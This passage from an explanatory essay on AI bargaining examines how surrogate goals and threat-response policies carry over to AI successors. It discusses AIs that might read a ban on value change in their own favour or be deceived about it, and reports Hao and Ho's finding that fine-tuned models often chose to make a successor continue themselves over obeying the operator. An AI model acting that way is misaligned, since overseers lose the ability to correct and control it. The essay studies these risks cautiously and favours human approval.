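Baumann considers several ways to make a surrogate goal last. One, mentioned earlier, is for the AI to value the new goals for their own sake, but a commitment never to change them would also rule out changes that later turn out to be desirable for other reasons. Another is a trigger that activates the surrogate goal only when somebody makes a threat. Until then, the AI has only its original goals, and based on those it wants its successor to have the same trigger. But the trigger has to distinguish threats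 from offers of mutually beneficial trade, and the AI may still want to change the surrogate goal once a threat has activated it.

Baumann's last option doesn't require changing the agent's goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the best policy for all situations and sticks to it, instead of choosing the best action at each moment. If the best policy is to respond to threats about platinum spheres as though it minded the spheres, it does so. It has no added goal to delete, but its successor would have to reason the same way to keep the policy.

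### Adopt the goal before setting demands

If an AI adopts a surrogate goal after setting its demand, the goal cannot lower that demand, as Alice's choice between 50 and 60 showed. DiGiovanni explains that only an agent that already minds a surrogate threat has a reason not to inflate its demands.

DiGiovanni leaves open exactly which decisions developers should defer to the successor. One possible test is whether the best choice would change if a clash became less harmful. If it would, the successor should make that choice once it has the surrogate goal.

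The demand fails this test, and so do some less obvious decisions. In the earlier dispute over a resource worth 100, Alice thought there was an 85% chance that Bob would demand 40 and a 15% chance that he would demand 50. Suppose he has already locked in his demand, and Alice can pay 8 to find out what it is. She could then demand whatever he left over, which would be worth 58.5 on average before the cost.

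| | An AI that values a clash at −20 | Alice, who values it at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best demand without the information** | 50 | 60 |
| **Average payoff without the information** | 50 | 51 |
| **Average payoff with it, before the cost** | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| **Value of the information** | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The AI would pay 8 for the information and Alice wouldn't. If she decides whether to buy it before handing over, she has already made part of the bargaining strategy depend on a clash not hurting her.

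The same applies to decisions about when to commit, what to do if bargaining fails and how stubborn to make any subagents. A developer could also inflate demands without naming a number, by training the successor to be a tough negotiator and adding the surrogate goal afterwards. If the toughness has become a habit, the new goal may not reduce it. The developer can still decide how to train the successor for tasks unrelated to conflict.

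Baumann gives another reason to adopt the surrogate goal first. An agent may want other defences against threats, such as a commitment never to give in. These defences make threateners worse off, so a threatener might punish the agent for adopting them. If the agent already has a surrogate goal, the threatener is more likely to target that goal than anything the agent originally cared about.

In the terms of DiGiovanni's bargaining model, delegating to a successor with a surrogate goal is a partial commitment, which leaves the demands open. A counterpart would need to verify that the goal came before the demands. Inspecting the finished system might not reveal that order, so the counterpart might also need a trustworthy record of the successor's training.

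### Passing on a policy instead of a goal

An AI can deflect threats without changing what it values. DiGiovanni's concession equivalence, introduced earlier, requires only that the AI respond to a surrogate threat as it would to an equally credible ordinary threat that is slightly worse for the threatener. The threatener then prefers the surrogate threat, and neither side has much reason to change its demands, although DiGiovanni notes that the threatener might ask for slightly more.

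A policy for responding to threats is narrower than a new goal. A successor that inherits the policy doesn't have to care about platinum spheres or burning money at any other time. It also doesn't mind if somebody carries out a surrogate threat, so it has no reason to prevent that by deflecting the threat a second time.

The successor may not want to follow such a policy when a threat is made. Suppose a threatener demands 100 dollars and the policy is to give in half the time. Once the threatener has made a surrogate threat, following the policy costs the AI 50 dollars on average, while refusing costs it nothing. An AI free to replace itself at that point would build a successor without the policy.

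Before anyone makes a threat, the same AI should want its successor to have the policy, since otherwise threats would target what it really cares about. The dangerous time for a handover is therefore during a negotiation. A counterpart would need assurance that the policy still binds the new system while a threat is pending. An AI with a genuine surrogate goal would have no such reason to refuse, although it might still try to deflect the threat to something else.

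The AI should instruct its successor to give in to surrogate threats as often as it gives in to ordinary ones, rather than at a fixed rate. If the successor gives in to ordinary threats 30% of the time instead of 50%, its rate for surrogate threats has to fall to 30% too. The three-step method that Oesterheld and colleagues tested could make this adjustment automatically, because it sends the rewritten threat to whichever model makes the decision. They didn't test it across a change of models.

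### When a ban on value change gets in the way

Developers may unintentionally prevent a successor from using an SPI. In DiGiovanni's example, they try to prevent misalignment by forbidding an AI from changing its values without human approval. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity. The surviving AI can no longer get approval, so it can't adopt a surrogate goal that might make later conflicts less destructive.

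DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and argues that this would add very little risk of misalignment. If humans are extinct, that seems right as far as protecting people is concerned, because human oversight has already ended. But the exception as DiGiovanni words it would also cover an AI that can't reach anyone during an hour-long network failure.

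The AI would have to judge whether the change was really a surrogate goal and whether it had lost contact with humans. A hostile counterpart could try to deceive it about both, for example by cutting its communications and suggesting a "surrogate goal" that served the counterpart. The exception would also make violations harder to identify, because an auditor would have to reconstruct what the AI knew at the time. Under a strict ban, the auditor would only have to check whether the AI had changed its values without approval.

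An AI determined to change its values might ignore either version of the rule. The additional risk therefore comes mainly from AIs that try to follow the rule but make mistakes, and from AIs that interpret exceptions in their own favour.

Hao and Ho's results give some reason for caution about letting an AI decide how its successor turns out. In 96% of responses to another hypothetical choice, the five original models chose to train their successor to follow the human operator. Hao and Ho then trained versions of these models on statements about what "I" refers to, none of which included preferences or intentions. Versions that identified with their goals, their preferences or their model family chose the operator in only 41% to 46% of responses, and in 43% to 48% they chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves.

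The models only answered multiple-choice questions, and none built a successor. Their answers show that a small change in training can greatly affect how a model says it would use control over a successor, but they don't show that an AI would abuse an exception for surrogate goals. Developers would need stronger evidence before relying on an AI's own judgment here.

They could get much of the benefit without an exception. For example, they could approve a particular surrogate goal in advance and specify when it takes effect. They would have to foresee the circumstances well enough to choose a suitable goal, but they could examine it before deployment. They could also give the AI a concession-equivalent policy or a renegotiation clause. Neither changes the AI's values, so a ban on value changes alone would permit both, though a broader ban on changes to how the AI makes decisions might not.

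Early choices can also influence successors without forbidding anything. DiGiovanni notes that an AI's views on decision theory aren't self-correcting. If those views affect whether an AI has a reason to use SPIs, later AIs' incentives may depend on what earlier AIs or their developers believed.

A ban on value change can even help an SPI survive if developers impose it after installing the surrogate goal, though the same ban would block the goal if imposed first. In the two-generation Demand Game, suppose the ban also covers the values of successors. The first-generation AIs then can't tell the second generation to care about letters instead of leaders unless humans approve. Humans could still approve other changes, which avoids the main drawback of making the goals permanent.
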